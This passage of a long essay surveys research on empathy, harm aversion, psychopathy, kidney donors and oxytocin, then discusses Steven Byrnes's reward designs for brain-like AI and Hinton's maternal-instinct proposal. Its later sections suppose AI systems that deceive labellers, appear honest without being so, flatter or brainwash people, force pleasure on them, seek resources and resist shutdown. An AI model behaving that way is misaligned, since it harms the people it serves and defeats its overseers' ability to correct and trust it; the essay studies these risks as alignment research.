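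How much people share someone's pain also depends on what they think of that person. In *Empathic neural responses are modulated by the perceived fairness of others*, Singer, Seymour and colleagues (2006) had 16 men and 16 women play a game for money with two actors. The participant could send an actor 10 points, which were tripled. The actor could then send back up to 10 points, which were also tripled. One actor returned generous amounts and the other little. The participants then lay in the scanner while each actor received painful shocks.

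Both sexes showed an empathic response when the fair player was in pain. When the unfair player was in pain, the women's response was only slightly weaker, but the men's disappeared. The men also showed more activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region that responds to rewards, especially if they said they wanted revenge. Singer and colleagues warn that physical punishment may appeal more to men than other kinds would, and the study tested only 16 people of each sex, which is too few to say much about men and women in general. More importantly, the same shock can be painful or pleasing to watch, depending on how the viewer regards the person receiving it. Sympathy is therefore a weak restraint on someone who believes the victim deserves the pain.

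### What people pay to avoid hurting a stranger

Brain scans can show that people react to pain, but not how much the reaction restrains them. Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014), in *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, measured that restraint in money. In each of 80 pairs of strangers, they made one person the decider and the other the receiver. The decider sat alone and made about 150 choices, such as between 7 shocks for £10 and 10 shocks for £15. The decider always got the money, but the shocks went to the decider in half of the choices and to the receiver in the other half. Nobody would learn who had chosen what, and only one choice was carried out, at the end.

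People put a higher price on a stranger's pain than on their own. In *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others* (University of Oxford), participants gave up an average of 20p to prevent a shock to themselves and 40p to prevent one to the stranger. They wanted 30p to add a shock to themselves and 50p to add one to the stranger. They also took longer over choices that affected the stranger, and *A shocking result* (Fradera, 2014) reports that those who slowed down the most tended to be the kindest.

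Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, give the model behind these prices. Leaving aside an adjustment for the fact that people dislike losses more than they like gains, the value of switching to an option with extra money Δ*m* and extra shocks Δ*s* is

Δ*V* = (1 − κ)Δ*m* − κΔ*s*

where κ is a person's harm aversion, between 0 and 1. Each person has one κ for shocks to themselves and another for shocks to a stranger. Setting Δ*V* to zero gives the price at which somebody is indifferent, which is κ/(1 − κ) units of money per shock. When κ is 0, the person will inflict any number of shocks for any gain at all. When it is 0.5, each shock costs one unit, and when it is 0.9, it costs nine. No sum is enough when κ is 1, but at any lower value a large enough reward buys the harm. In this respect harm aversion resembles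 the penalty *h* that would stop Russell's coffee robot, which also works only while the penalty exceeds the gain.

In the 2015 experiment, a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that raises serotonin levels, raised the price of a shock from 35p to 60p for oneself and from 44p to 73p for a stranger. Levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, removed the extra concern for the stranger. In the 2014 experiment, people with more psychopathic traits were more willing to shock both the stranger and themselves. The citalopram and psychopathy findings fit Blair's later theory better than his first one, because they suggest that aversion to others' pain comes partly from a general aversion to anything bad.

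It is less clear why people put a higher price on strangers' pain than on their own. Crockett and colleagues suggest that people can't tell how badly a shock hurts somebody else, so they err on the side of caution. The preference is also fragile, since it vanished in *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* (2025) when shocks let participants avoid losing money instead of gaining it. Volz and colleagues, in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making* (2017), found that people accept fewer shocks to earn money for somebody else than to earn it for themselves. Crockett's deciders were not especially generous either, since they gave only about 20 per cent of their winnings to charity.

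The sums in these experiments were also small. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* describes an online version with imaginary shocks, in which participants chose the option with fewer shocks in 46 per cent of trials when a stranger would suffer and in 37 per cent when they themselves would. They gave more weight to the stranger's pain than to their own, but still took the money more often than not. *What we say and what we do* found that people choosing between money and another person's pain were far more willing to take the money when it was real than when the choice was hypothetical. Most people have some harm aversion, but how much they show depends on what is at stake and how the question is put.

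### When the brain cannot weigh other people's interests

Concern for others must compete with self-interest before it affects what a person does, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) seems necessary for this. *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* (Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) compared 25 patients with vmPFC damage, 15 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain and 40 healthy people. On each trial, participants could rest for one credit or squeeze a handle hard for up to ten. The credits went to the participant on some trials and to an anonymous stranger on others.

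The patients with vmPFC damage earned as much for themselves as the other participants did. For the stranger, they earned 27 per cent fewer credits than healthy people and 24 per cent fewer than patients with damage elsewhere. The effect came mainly from damage near the midline. Patients with damage further to the side were relatively more generous, which may explain why earlier studies of a few patients each had conflicting results. "The vmPFC" is therefore too broad a label for the part of the brain that does this weighing.

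Prefrontal damage in infancy has much worse effects than in adulthood. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues at the University of Iowa described a young woman and a young man who had suffered such damage before they were 16 months old. A vehicle had run over one, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the other at three months. Both appeared to recover fully. They grew up in stable homes with educated parents, and their siblings were well adjusted. But the woman stole from her family, attacked people and was dangerously insensitive to her baby. The man also stole and sometimes assaulted people, and neither showed remorse.

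Both patients scored normally on tests of general knowledge, verbal reasoning and memory. But they reasoned about moral dilemmas like ten-year-olds, thinking mostly about how to avoid punishment. Patients who suffer similar damage as adults can still explain social rules correctly. The Iowa team had studied more than 25 such patients, who seldom stole or attacked anyone and whose bad decisions mostly hurt themselves.

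Two patients can't establish much, but Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues (2014), in *Arrested development*, found the same pattern in a larger group. They asked people whose vmPFC had been damaged at different ages about 50 imaginary situations. The earlier the damage, the more often a patient approved of breaking a moral rule for personal gain. One patient thought it would be fine to harm an annoying boss, according to the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral competency* (2014). The same patients usually approved of telling a lie to save other people from injury, so they gave some weight to others' welfare, but not enough when it conflicted with their own interests.

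The most likely explanation is that the vmPFC helps a child learn from other people's reactions, and that an adult who has already learned can partly manage without it. Good parents, good examples and plenty of instruction were not enough for the two Iowa patients. But these patients are poor models of a dangerous intelligence, because they were also bad at planning. In a card game they kept choosing the decks with large immediate wins and larger losses later, and neither could hold a job.

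### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is better evidence that intelligent people can lack restraint, because many people with psychopathic traits plan well. The standard measure is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which Robert Hare developed for prisoners. An interviewer gives up to two points for each of 20 traits, including lack of remorse, callousness, lying and impulsiveness. The earlier estimates of 4 per cent, or of 5 to 10 per cent, are probably too high for psychopathy as measured by this checklist. Ana Sanz-García and colleagues pooled 15 studies of 11,497 adults in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (2021). They estimated the prevalence at 4.5 per cent across all measures, but only 1.2 per cent with Hare's checklist.

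Psychopathic traits seem to be only slightly rarer among clever people, which suggests that intelligence does not bring restraint with it. In *A meta-analytic review of the Dark Triad–intelligence connection* (2013), Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues considered whether unusually clever people exploit others because they can, or whether less clever people do so to make up for what they lack. Across 48 samples, they found no more than a trivial correlation between mental ability and any of the "dark triad" traits, which are psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a cold readiness to manipulate people). Olga Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues reviewed 143 studies in 2019 and found a correlation of about −0.07 between psychopathy and intelligence, which means that differences in intelligence account for about half of one per cent of the differences in psychopathy.

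This is strong evidence against the argument from human harmlessness, which depends on the premise that whatever keeps people from hurting each other comes with their intelligence. The evidence is limited because many of the samples consist of students who filled in questionnaires, few of whom would count as psychopaths on Hare's checklist. Psychopathic offenders also have particular weaknesses, such as learning slowly which choices lead to punishment, but these are narrow and do not prevent a person from being good at mathematics or fraud.

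The exact deficit in psychopathy is less certain. *Psychopathy to Altruism* cites a meta-analysis of 26 studies in which psychopathic people had trouble recognising all the basic emotions, especially fear and sadness. *Psychophysiology of facial emotion recognition in psychopathy dimensions and oxytocin's role*, a 2025 review, finds that affective empathy is generally weak in psychopathy but the evidence on cognitive empathy is mixed. The textbook account, in which psychopaths understand other people's feelings perfectly but don't share them, is therefore too simple.

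Many scientists have reported a small or sluggish amygdala in psychopaths, but critics think the findings look more consistent than they are. *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?* counted every comparison in the original studies of brain structure, including those that found no difference. Even without exploratory studies, 460 results (67 per cent) were null. Review articles cited the positive results far more often. Scans of brain activity are not much clearer. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* cites experiments in which people with high psychopathy scores had stronger amygdala responses to emotional pictures than other people.

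Attention may explain some of this conflict. *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths* contrasts theories that explain psychopathy by a lack of fear with theories that psychopaths fail to notice anything irrelevant to their current goal. In 2013 Harma Meffert and colleagues showed films of hands hurting or caressing each other to 18 psychopathic offenders and a group of other men. The offenders' brains responded less than the other men's when they simply watched, but most of the difference disappeared when the researchers asked them to feel what the people in the films were feeling. So at least some psychopaths seem able to feel empathy but rarely do so unprompted. Potential victims would still be at risk, because they can't rely on someone being there to prompt it.

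### People who give a kidney to a stranger

If psychopathy lies at one end of a range, unusually caring people should lie at the other. Marsh looked for them among people who had given a kidney to a stranger. Such donors are rare. *Choosing Not to Eat Meat* reports more than 1,000 in Britain and about 4,000 in the United States between 2001 and 2022. They undergo major surgery for somebody they may never meet, so they are probably not acting for show or out of habit.

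Marsh and colleagues scanned 19 kidney donors and 20 other people for *Neural and cognitive characteristics of extraordinary altruists* (2014). The donors' right amygdala was about 8 per cent larger on average and responded more strongly to frightened faces. The donors were also better at recognising fear. Georgetown University Medical Center's *Brain Structure of Kidney Donors May Make Them More Altruistic* (2014) presents them as more sensitive to distress, the reverse of what researchers had reported in psychopaths. That comparison is weaker than it first seemed, because the study included only 19 donors and researchers dispute the findings on psychopaths' amygdalas.

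Later work relies less on one brain structure. In *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress*, donors and non-donors waited for a painful stimulus and also watched a stranger wait for one. The patterns of activity in the anterior insula during the two experiences were more alike in donors, especially when they had not been told to empathise. Rhoads, O'Connell and colleagues (2023), in *Neural responses underlying extraordinary altruists' generosity for socially distant others*, traced donors' generosity to the value their brains assign to the welfare of people they hardly know. They also taught ordinary people a meditation meant to cultivate kindness, but it did not make them more generous. If a short course can't change this value much in adults, it may have to develop earlier in life.

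### Oxytocin

The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, produces the hormone oxytocin. Oxytocin causes contractions during childbirth and makes milk flow, and in rats and sheep it helps mothers begin caring for their young. It also acts on the amygdala and other brain regions that respond to social signals. These effects made it an obvious candidate for a chemical that makes people kind.

*Oxytocin increases trust in humans* (2005), by Michael Kosfeld and colleagues, seemed to confirm the idea. Men inhaled oxytocin or a placebo and then decided how much money to entrust to a stranger who might keep it all. Thirteen of the 29 men given oxytocin handed over the maximum, compared with 6 of the 29 given the placebo. In *A registered replication study on oxytocin and trust* (2020), Carolyn Declerck and colleagues repeated the experiment with 677 men and found no overall effect. Hasse Walum and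 colleagues had already calculated in 2016 that a typical oxytocin experiment on healthy people had about a 16 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size, which makes it likely that many of the published positive results are due to chance.

Other experiments suggested that oxytocin leads people to favour some people at others' expense. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported in 2010 that it made men more generous to their own group and more willing to act against a rival group that threatened theirs. These experiments were also small, so the evidence for a "dark side of oxytocin" deserves as much suspicion as the evidence for its benefits. In the 2025 experiment on shocks and money losses, which the researchers registered in advance, oxytocin restored people's extra concern for the stranger, apparently because they came to see the task more as harming somebody.

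Even the animal evidence has become more complicated. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, and drugs that block oxytocin interfere with this. But in a 2023 study by Kristen Berendzen and colleagues, voles bred without the oxytocin receptor still formed pairs and raised their pups. Oxytocin may well affect how strongly mammals respond to each other, but nobody has shown that it is the source of human restraint.

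### Where empathy fails

People feel more for members of their own group. In 2009 Xiaojing Xu and colleagues scanned Chinese and white students while they watched a needle go into somebody's cheek, and the anterior cingulate responded less when the person was of the other race. Grit Hein and colleagues (2010) linked such differences to behaviour. In their study, 16 Swiss football fans saw another man receive painful shocks and could choose to take half of the shocks themselves. They helped supporters of their own club more often than supporters of a rival. Activity in the anterior insula predicted who would help a fellow fan, and activity in the nucleus accumbens when a rival was in pain predicted who would refuse to help him.

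Empathy also increases too little with the number of victims. In a 1992 survey by William Desvousges and colleagues, people were willing to pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. In a more famous study from 2007, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people gave more than twice as much to a hungry girl with a name and a photograph as they gave in response to statistics about millions of hungry people. Maximilian Maier and colleagues could not reproduce this with about 1,000 participants in 2023. But the general problem remains, because hardly anyone feels a thousand times worse about a thousand deaths than about one.

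Part of the reason is that people protect themselves from what they expect to feel. In *Escaping affect* (2011), Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne showed participants either one child or eight children from Darfur. Those who expected a request for money felt less compassion for eight than for one, while those who expected no request did not. Cameron and others later let people choose repeatedly between describing a person in a photograph and trying to feel what that person felt. Across several experiments, participants chose empathy about 35 per cent of the time and said it was harder work. People also avoid situations that would move them. When James Andreoni and colleagues posted charity collectors at a supermarket, many shoppers used another door to avoid being asked, though those who were asked gave more often.

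The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that these defects are serious. He compares empathy to a spotlight, which lights up one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. One of his main examples is a 1995 experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues. Participants heard about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for treatment, and could move her ahead of children who needed it more. About a third of those who tried to stay objective moved her up, compared with nearly three quarters of those who had imagined how she felt. Bloom adds that leaders stir up sympathy for victims in order to start wars. He would rather rely on reasoning and on compassion, by which he means concern for people without sharing their pain.

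Bloom can also cite evidence that empathy restrains people less than almost everyone assumes. David Vachon, Donald Lynam and Jarrod Johnson pooled the research in *The (Non)Relation Between Empathy and Aggression* (2014) and found that empathy accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in aggression. This is a problem for Blair's theory, though poor measurement may partly explain the result. Most of the studies used questionnaires, on which callous people can overstate their empathy. In 2016 Vachon and Lynam designed a new questionnaire that included items on whether people enjoy others' suffering, and it predicted aggression much better.

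Other psychologists reply that the faults Bloom describes come from how people use empathy. Jamil Zaki argues that people can widen or narrow their empathy to suit their aims, so its bias towards friends partly reflects what they want to feel. The findings on kidney donors partly support him, because in these people strong feeling has not displaced fairness. The donors respond strongly to a stranger's fear, but *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* (Amormino, Ploe and Marsh, 2022) found that 61 of them were also more committed than 58 other people to helping everyone impartially.

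Singer's later research is more favourable to Bloom. She told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society in an interview that sharing somebody's suffering produces negative feelings, whereas compassion produces positive ones, and that people can train compassion. But her volunteers had ordinary affective empathy before they started, so their training can't show whether compassion would develop without it. Bloom also cites autistic people, many of whom score low on empathy but who are no more inclined to exploit others than anyone else. Simon Baron-Cohen, who studies autism, answers that autistic people mainly have trouble working out what other people feel, and are often very upset once they know.

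## Sympathy and approval as rewards for a machine

An engineer who wanted a machine to find human suffering unpleasant would have to write code to make it do so. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has spent years trying to work out what that code should be. He imagines that somebody discovers how the human cortex learns, builds a brain-like AGI and asks him what to put in its reward function. If nobody has a good answer, he expects the AGI to be a "ruthless sociopath" that lies and cheats whenever this brings more reward. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he considers giving the machine altered versions of two human drives, sympathy and the wish for approval.

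Byrnes's plan is for machines that get their goals mainly from rewards. It would be less useful if general intelligence comes from language models, which pick up much of their behaviour from human text. Byrnes doubts this will happen, but many AI researchers disagree.

### A learner with a built-in teacher

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It has almost no knowledge at birth and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules largely fixed by the genes. It sends out reward signals, which make whatever the animal was just doing or thinking more attractive if they are positive and less attractive if they are negative.

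Hunger is a simple example. When an animal is short of food, a group of neurons in the hypothalamus makes it feel hungry, makes getting food rewarding, and reduces its fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. These neurons don't need to encode what a restaurant is, because the learning subsystem learns that. The reward then gives a hungry person a reason to go to one.

The hunger neurons are well established, as is the close match between the activity of some dopamine neurons and the error signals that train reinforcement-learning programs. An essay in the magazine Asterisk also cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if most of the brain's detailed innate instructions were in those regions and the cortex relied on learning.

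The same essay calls Byrnes's theory "far from validated in its details". The sharp division between the two parts is also disputable. Elizabeth Spelke and other developmental psychologists think babies start out with some understanding of objects and people. If they are right, the cortex is less of a blank slate than Byrnes supposes.

### How a fixed circuit can respond to a friend's sadness

Hunger is easy to wire up because the body signals directly that it is short of food. The hypothalamus receives no such signal when a friend is sad. The idea "my friend is sad" is a pattern of activity among neurons in the cortex that depends on what each person has learned, and genes cannot specify a connection to a pattern that does not exist at birth. Byrnes calls this a symbol-grounding problem. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he gives the example of an acquaintance, Rita, whose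 remark about politics implies that she thinks he is stupid. The remark stings, but he has to understand English, politics and Rita to recognize it as an insult.

Part of his answer draws on the fear of spiders. The brainstem has crude innate detectors, and one of them may respond to anything small that skitters. When it fires, the heart speeds up. Elsewhere in the brain, a "short-term predictor" receives signals from the cortex and learns which ones come just before this reaction. Once trained, it can trigger the reaction by itself, so a person's heart races when they hear that there is a spider behind them. The predictor has connected a learned idea of a spider to an innate response, although the genes contain no such idea.

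Sympathy needs more machinery, because the feeling belongs to somebody else. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) proposes the following sequence:

1. Innate detectors respond to faces, voices and ways of walking, and switch on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking of a person". Through a predictor, the mere thought of someone can switch it on too.
2. Other predictors learn from a person's own experience which activity in the cortex goes with feeling good or bad.
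3. When the signal for a person comes on, the brain stops attending to its own bodily sensations for a fraction of a second. Any idea of a feeling that is active in the cortex at that moment is probably about the other person.
4. The predictors respond to that idea as they would to the person's own feeling. The steering subsystem receives "bad feeling" together with "I am thinking of a person", and can treat the combination as "that person feels bad".

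Byrnes calls the brief echo in step 4 a transient empathetic simulation. It is quicker than ordinary empathy and need not involve kindness, since envy and gloating also depend on registering what someone else feels.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks most of this is unnecessary. He argued in 2023 that empathy arises by itself in any agent that learns to predict its own rewards. Seeing someone else take a punch resembles taking one, so the bad feeling carries over. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes answers that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things; a person can like feta but not tofu, for example. A punch to someone else never hurts the observer, so ordinary learning should gradually remove the carried-over feeling. The feeling lasts in Byrnes's own model because the predictors in step 2 learn only while a person is attending to their own body, so seeing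 others punched never corrects them.

If Millidge is right, a brain-like machine might acquire some empathy without anyone designing it in. Psychopathy is evidence against this, but it is not decisive, because it might involve damage to a process that usually does run by itself. People who cannot feel pain but are distressed by injuries are a problem for Byrnes's view, unless they draw on other kinds of unpleasant experience.

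Songbirds provide some indirect support. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. According to Asterisk, its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note moves closer to the memorised song or further from it. This shows that a brain can compute a reward from something it has learned, though it doesn't show that human sympathy works this way. Byrnes says he is sure of the detectors and the spider predictor, feels "pretty good" about the shift of attention, and regards the social circuit built on them as speculative. Nobody has found the neurons that would signal "I am thinking of a person". His best guess is that they are in the medial preoptic area, a part of the hypothalamus.

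### Four rewards from one circuit

The proposed circuit turns another person's apparent feeling into a reward for the observer. Byrnes describes it in words, but his description comes to roughly

*r* = *a* × *f* × *p*

Here *p* is how good or bad the other person seems to feel, and *f* is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. The observer's arousal, *a*, reflects how much the encounter matters. If a friend is in pain (*p* = −1, *f* = 1) and the encounter matters a lot (*a* = 1), the reward is −1, which is unpleasant. If the person in pain is an enemy (*f* = −1), the reward is +1. If it is somebody who hardly seems to matter (*f* = 1, *a* = 0.1), the reward is −0.1, which is easy to ignore. The change of sign between friend and enemy would explain why the men in Singer's experiment lost their empathy for the unfair player.

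The wish for approval comes from the same circuit. The circuit responds most strongly when another person makes eye contact or says hello, and at those moments that person is usually thinking about whoever they are greeting. People therefore learn to want others to feel good about them in particular, as well as to want others to feel good in general. *Social drives 1* (2025) names the four resulting cases.

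| | The other person is not thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: you want them to feel good | Approval Reward: you want them to feel good about you |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

Approval Reward also works when nobody is present, because imagining a friend's admiration is slightly pleasant. Byrnes suspects that many people imagine such admiration thousands of times a day without noticing, and that the habit develops into pride. Someone whose friends value honesty comes to enjoy being honest even when no one will know. He thinks this largely explains why people follow social norms, and why many want to be good people as well as wanting good things to happen.

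The theory explains a lot with few assumptions, but there is little direct evidence for it. Rats will free a trapped rat, but apparently only if they feel friendly towards it. This fits the theory, but Byrnes points out that the rats may simply find the squeak of a contented rat rewarding. He attributes psychopathy to low arousal, which would weaken both sympathy and the wish for approval but not hunger. However, some callous people care a great deal about status. To explain them, he needs a separate drive to be feared, and each extra drive makes the theory harder to refute.

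A theory of the brain could be useful for designing a machine even if the theory is wrong. Russell's coffee-fetching robot needed a penalty for harming people, and Mallah objected that there were too many harms to list. Penalising a machine for believing that someone is suffering would cover harms that no programmer had thought of, as long as the machine recognised that they caused suffering.

Byrnes would leave out the two hostile rewards by making *f* always positive. A machine wouldn't need spite to stand up to a bully, since it could oppose him out of sympathy for his victims. But if the machine understands other people's feelings through its own, it might fail to recognise spite in people if it had never felt any. He therefore allows that it may need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

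### Sympathy without consent

With Sympathy Reward alone, the machine would want people to feel as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, whether or not they agreed to its methods. Byrnes's example is a superintelligence that straps everyone to tables and puts them on heroin drips. It might also kill everyone and fill the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce the most pleasure. Such a machine would have the same reasons as Bostrom's pi-calculating machine to seek resources and resist shutdown.

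People feel a weaker version of this pull. Sympathy gives someone a reason to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, or to step in when the friend is struggling with something he finds meaningful. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward keeps most people from doing such things. They would be ashamed to be the kind of person who drugs a friend, and they know the friend would object.

A machine that wanted people's immediate approval would flatter them, and one that cared about their long-term approval might take control and brainwash them into adoring it. Honesty also wins approval, but a machine would more easily learn to appear honest, because a listener's immediate reaction depends on how honest the speaker seems. Byrnes also worries that human pride may need an occasional real risk of being exposed, which a machine far more powerful than people would not face.

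He hopes that the two drives can correct each other. If Sympathy Reward is extremely strong, the machine maximises pleasure at any cost, and if it is extremely weak, it has no effect. He argues that at some strength in between, it should do something useful without dominating everything else. He admits that the argument is not conclusive and that nobody knows the right setting. A useful range might not exist, because the strength at which sympathy starts to change the machine's plans could already be enough to override people's wishes. People are some evidence that a balance is possible, but they have never had the power to force pleasure on everybody.

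A balance might also shift over time. A machine that respected social norms could still change them gradually, over years, until people accepted being drugged into bliss. Byrnes replies that a machine with enough foresight to plan this would also foresee the result, and its pride in respecting people would count against pursuing it. This is reasonable if the machine's idea of respect stays the same, but that idea might change along with the norms, in which case the machine might be proud of each change it made.

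### Too few beings or too many

Both rewards depend on what the machine treats as a person. A machine that defines this too narrowly may be as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria, while one that defines it too broadly could spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes thinks Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, made the second mistake when he tried in 2022 to protect the company's chatbot LaMDA, which he believed was sentient.

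Sympathy can also lead people to limit whom they sympathize with. Another person's pain is unpleasant to think about, and helping is only one way to end the unpleasantness. *Social drives 1* notes that someone can also look away, stop seeing the sufferer as a person, come to regard him as an enemy or as unimportant, or decide that he is really fine. Cameron and Payne's participants may have done something similar when they expected a request for money. A machine that could control its own attention might learn to do the same. A programmer would therefore have to reward it for continuing to pay attention to the sufferer, as well as for what it feels when it does.

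Byrnes is inclined to make the machine care only about people, with animals benefiting because people mostly want them treated well "when it's costless". But good treatment is rarely costless, so under his proposal farm animals would be treated about as they are now. The proposal would also depend entirely on what the machine's detectors classify as a person.

### What the programmers would have to supply

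To have either reward, a machine must have concepts of human emotions, and code outside its learned model must be able to read them. Otherwise the reward function faces the same problem as the hypothalamus and can't tell which of millions of internal patterns means "sad". Programmers could copy the brain's solution by giving the machine emotions of its own and using them to label what it thinks others feel. They could also let it watch a great many videos of people, then search its network for the patterns that stand for emotions and label those by hand. Byrnes leans towards the second approach. He rejects designing the concepts in advance because "sad" is useful mostly through its connections to faces, voices and situations, which the machine has to learn.

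The machine must also use these concepts whenever it meets or thinks about people. A machine that could tell when somebody was sad might still not consider people's feelings while planning a factory. Byrnes would build in detectors for human faces and voices, which already exist, and give the machine a mild reward for paying attention to people.

Finally, these thoughts have to trigger the rewards. Videos could teach sympathy but not the wish for approval, because the people on the screen aren't thinking about the machine. To learn that wish, the machine would have to talk to live people, who might give it a problem and say "great!" when it solved it. The programmers could choose whose praise counted, an advantage over parents, who can't choose whom their teenagers admire.

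That choice would not determine what the machine learned to do to get praise. Suppose it wants a man called Hugh to approve of it. Hugh was pleased every time he praised the machine, but it may not have been honest every time, so pleasing Hugh is the simpler lesson. Byrnes therefore prefers to start from something the machine already enjoys. A person who loves wine tends to admire wine experts, and then takes pride in becoming one. Similarly, a machine that found confusion unpleasant might come to admire people who explain things clearly, and take pride in telling the truth even when the truth annoys its listeners.

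Byrnes would ask this "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" for advice on how to protect the world from other dangerous AI, but would not let it act alone. He expects the plan to fail but likes the alternatives even less. His main evidence for the plan is his own experience, since he believes his scruples about honesty developed this way. He concedes that he doesn't clearly understand how the mechanism works. He also has no independent way of knowing whether pride in honesty would keep the AI from lying when a lie would please everyone.

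### When to stop correcting the machine

Suppose people label thousands of a machine's statements as honest or dishonest, and these labels shape what it finds attractive. The programmers then face the further difficulty of deciding whether to keep adding labels as the machine becomes more capable.

If labelling continues, the machine may eventually become better at persuasion than its labellers are at spotting deception. They would then mark some clever falsehoods as honest, and each mistake would make such falsehoods more attractive to the machine. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once somebody aims at it. New technology makes the problem worse by creating situations the labellers can't judge.

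If the programmers stop labeling, the labels stay fixed while the machine's understanding changes. It might have learned to call a statement honest when every sentence in it was true. Later it could discover how to mislead people by choosing which true sentences to tell them, and it would still classify those statements as honest.

According to Byrnes's *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, a gosling learns what its mother looks like between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, and the circuit then stops updating. Stopping is safe because the mother will look much the same next week, but a gosling that sees a boot during those hours will follow the boot instead, and nothing later corrects the mistake. Stopping is less safe for concepts like "honest" and "suffering", because a very capable machine might revise its whole picture of what a mind is.

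Byrnes finds both choices unacceptable but thinks people already face the same dilemma, since human values also either change or become outdated. If he had to choose, he would mostly keep updating, as people do. He also hopes to put off some of the difficulty by having the machine think about new technologies before anyone builds them. That would not remove the difficulty, because hard thinking about philosophy might change the machine's concepts as much as an invention would.

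### Maternal instincts

At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton said that a mother controlled by her baby was the only model we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one, so he proposed giving AI maternal instincts rather than general sympathy. He was still recommending them in 2026. He expects machines to become cleverer than people, so he thinks attempts to keep them submissive will fail. A machine that cared about people as a mother does would not want to lose the instinct, because it would not want them to die. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis supports him on this point, but it also implies that the machine would protect a badly made instinct just as firmly.

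Biologists know far more about parental care than about Byrnes's proposed sympathy circuit. Much of their work concerns the medial preoptic area, the part of the hypothalamus where Byrnes guesses the signal for a person might be. In 2014 Zheng Wu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues studied neurons there that contain the molecule galanin. When they destroyed these neurons in mice, both females and males became worse parents. Virgin male mice usually attack pups, but when the researchers activated the neurons with light, they stopped attacking and groomed the pups.

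In 2018 Johannes Kohl, Dulac and colleagues found that separate groups of these neurons control different parts of the behaviour. One group, which connects to the midbrain's periaqueductal grey, promotes grooming. Another connects to dopamine-producing areas and makes a mouse more willing to climb a barrier to reach a pup, but doesn't change how the mouse treats the pup once it gets there. A third, connected to the amygdala, makes the parent less interested in other adults. Maternal instinct is therefore several mechanisms rather than one, and an engineer might have to copy all of them.

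Experience and hormones also matter. Female rats that have never given birth tend to avoid pups at first but begin to care for them after about a week of constant contact. The hormones of pregnancy and birth make this change much faster. In people, the evidence comes mainly from brain scans, which can't establish causes the way the mouse experiments did.

These circuits respond to particular signals, such as a pup's smell and cries, rather than to welfare in general. A ewe learns the smell of her own lamb within hours of giving birth and usually butts other lambs away. Rodent mothers sometimes kill their young when conditions are bad. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy argued in *Mother Nature* (1999) that human mothers' commitment also depends on their circumstances, including how much help they have. A machine with a faithful copy of maternal instinct might therefore be devoted to a few people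 and drive the rest away.

Still, the psychologist Paul Gilbert says in Scientific American's *The Evolution and Cultivation of Compassion for the Dark Side* that caring for infants required parents to notice distress and work out what to do about it, and that the same mechanisms later evolved to work between friends and even strangers. If he is right, Hinton and Byrnes are interested in related mechanisms. Byrnes sees no need to copy love separately, because he thinks it relies on much the same engineering principles as his two rewards.

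Hinton's critics doubt that people should want to be in the baby's position. Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who created the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures, said at the same conference that he had framed the problem wrongly. CNN reported that she called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and said nobody should be asked to give up their dignity. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive, suggested building cooperative relationships between people and AI instead of trying to instil human values.

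Li's objection identifies a real weakness in Hinton's proposal. A good mother often overrules her baby, because the baby doesn't know that the stove is hot. A machine that treated adults the same way would share Sympathy Reward's main fault, caring how people feel without deferring to what they want. Hinton could answer that good parents let their children grow up, but then the instinct must include a sense of when to let go, and we learn nothing about that from the mouse experiments. Li's answer is incomplete too, because Li explains what people should insist on but not what would make a more intelligent machine comply.

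*Emotional Consciousness* (2008), by the philosopher Paul Thagard and Brandon Aubie, raises the question of whether a machine could have a maternal instinct at all. It models an emotion as the brain's combination of a judgement about a situation with its perception of changes in the body. On that theory, a machine without a body or some substitute for one could judge that a child was in danger without feeling anything about it. Hinton's proposal could still work, because it requires only the behaviour, but the theory makes it less likely that writing down the judgements alone would reproduce human maternal feeling.

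### Guardrails in place of feelings

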